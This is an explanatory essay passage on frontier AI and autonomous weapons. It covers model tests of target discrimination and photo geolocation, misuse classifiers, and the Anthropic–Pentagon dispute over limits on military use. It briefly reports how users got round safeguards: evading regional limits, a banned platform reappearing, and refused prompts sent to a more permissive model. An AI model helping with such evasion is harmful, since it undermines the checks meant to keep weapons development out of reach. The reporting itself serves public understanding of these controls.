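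How fast this happens is uncertain. Integration was the slow part of the work on Ukraine's kits, and in *Project Fetch* Claude helped most with a similar task, connecting unfamiliar hardware. But the robot dog in that experiment was a finished commercial product, and a home-made drone can fail in ways that only test flights reveal. Anthropic also expects materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now.

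Some actors steal drone software instead of writing it. According to Anthropic, a group linked to Russian espionage used Claude in an operation that stole the complete development kit for a drone vision system, then spent several days working out how the system worked.

### Narrower tests

Target discrimination might be a better candidate for a threshold, as the part of the autonomy stack that civilians need least in its complete form. Anthropic built something close to a test of it, in which models read invented social media posts about protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata, matched accounts belonging to the same person, and classified the people by their interest to an intelligence agency. The 200 tasks had a median length of about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished a task in about 11 minutes and was the best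 of the models at both matching accounts and classifying people.

In another test the models had to say where 6,000 ordinary photographs had been taken. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 km. The best human players of a similar guessing game have a median error of 151 km, though on different pictures.

Civilian demand for these skills is smaller, but banks link accounts to catch fraudsters, and journalists locate photographs to check whether they are genuine. A threshold on closed models also would not keep the ability out of reach, because Kimi K3, which anybody can download, matched Opus 5 and Mythos 5 at classifying people.

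A threshold on discrimination might also encourage developers to make models worse at telling an ambulance from an army truck, which would not stop a careless user. Khlaaf and colleagues instead want developers to remove personal data from the training of commercial models, and suggest that armed forces may have to keep their own AI separate from those models. These measures would protect individuals from being targeted by name, but would not affect a tracker that needs only the label "truck".

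### Controls on use

After finding misuse, Anthropic introduced classifiers that detect and block requests for help with weapons development. It expects them to be imperfect because the engineering is dual-use. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported cases of misuse, including attempts to use Claude on software for firearms, missiles, armed drones and bombs, with three cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Anthropic doesn't serve all of those places, so some of the users had probably evaded its regional limits.

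A company that hosts a model has an advantage over an export officer, who sees a form once, before the goods leave. The company can watch what a customer asks over weeks and notice when questions about following a cyclist turn into questions about fuzes. It can also cut off the customer's access in the middle of a project, which a government can't do with drones that have already shipped.

The advantage is smaller when users are careful. Anthropic has written most about this in biology, where it concluded that no classifier can both permit all the good uses and prevent the bad ones, because technical questions seldom reveal intent. It therefore uses trusted access programmes to check who the user is. In May 2026 it banned a platform for serving virologists in countries where Claude isn't available, but the platform was back within days. Its developers also used another company's more permissive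 model for prompts that Claude would refuse.

Requests for guidance software contain even fewer signs of misuse for a classifier to detect than requests about virology. A user can ask for a program that keeps a van in the center of the camera frame without mentioning explosives. A single company's usage controls will therefore catch people who are careless, persistent or open about their aims, and may slow down others. These controls have no effect on a model that runs on the user's own computer.

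### Anthropic, the Pentagon and a limit on use

The best-known dispute over a limit on use concerned a customer that was open about its military purposes. Anthropic had a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million, and the armed forces used Claude on classified networks. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) reports that Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human control. The Pentagon wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose.

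Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in a public statement on February 26, 2026. He called the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital and accepted that fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defence. But he objected that current frontier models were not reliable enough to select and engage targets without people, and that fully autonomous weapons lacked proper oversight. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability.

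The department replied that it had no wish to use AI for either purpose, but that Congress, the courts and military commanders set the limits on how the armed forces fight, and a supplier should not add its own. Government lawyers later argued that a company with such red lines might disable its model or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. That is a serious concern for any army that depends on software it doesn't control. The department's assurance about its intentions was weaker, because Directive 3000.09 lets it develop fully autonomous weapons after senior review, so "every lawful use" would include them.

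On February 27, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert military systems. OpenAI reached an agreement with Hegseth's department around the same time. The published terms allowed use for all lawful purposes but barred OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. This limit adds little to existing requirements, which is presumably why the department could accept it.

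Anthropic based its limit on a judgement about the technology at the time, and later evidence partly supports that judgement. In Anthropic's simulations, the best model's software hit a dull-coloured vehicle 8 percent of the time. However, those tests measured programs written by models, not models choosing targets, and Opus 5 did much better against easy targets than any weaker model. Anthropic's statement justified the limit by both the models' unreliability and the need for human judgement. Presumably only the first reason would lapse once the models become reliable.

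The scope of the limit is also uncertain, partly because "fully autonomous" has no agreed meaning. Frontier models are too large and slow to run on a small drone, so they are more likely to propose targets from a distant server or write the drone's software in advance. A ban on weapons that run on Claude might not cover a weapon whose software Claude wrote months earlier, and Anthropic couldn't easily detect either use on a classified network.

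The company sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes that a supplier must challenge separately. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California ruled for Anthropic (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026).

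Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, stresses that the order left the department free to reject Anthropic's terms and buy another company's model. But the department could not use the disagreement to make other agencies cut ties with Anthropic, or to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

Four weeks later, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, which heard the other case, sided with the Pentagon. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the result as a victory for the president that kept Anthropic out of military contracts. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the court found "ample support" for the supply chain risk label, with one judge dissenting, and Anthropic was considering its next steps.

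Even a complete win in court would have secured only the company's right to refuse. The Pentagon can buy from competitors that accept broader terms, much as a drone buyer can order from a country with looser export rules. One supplier's limit on use therefore restricts only its own model and doesn't determine whether the army fields the weapon.
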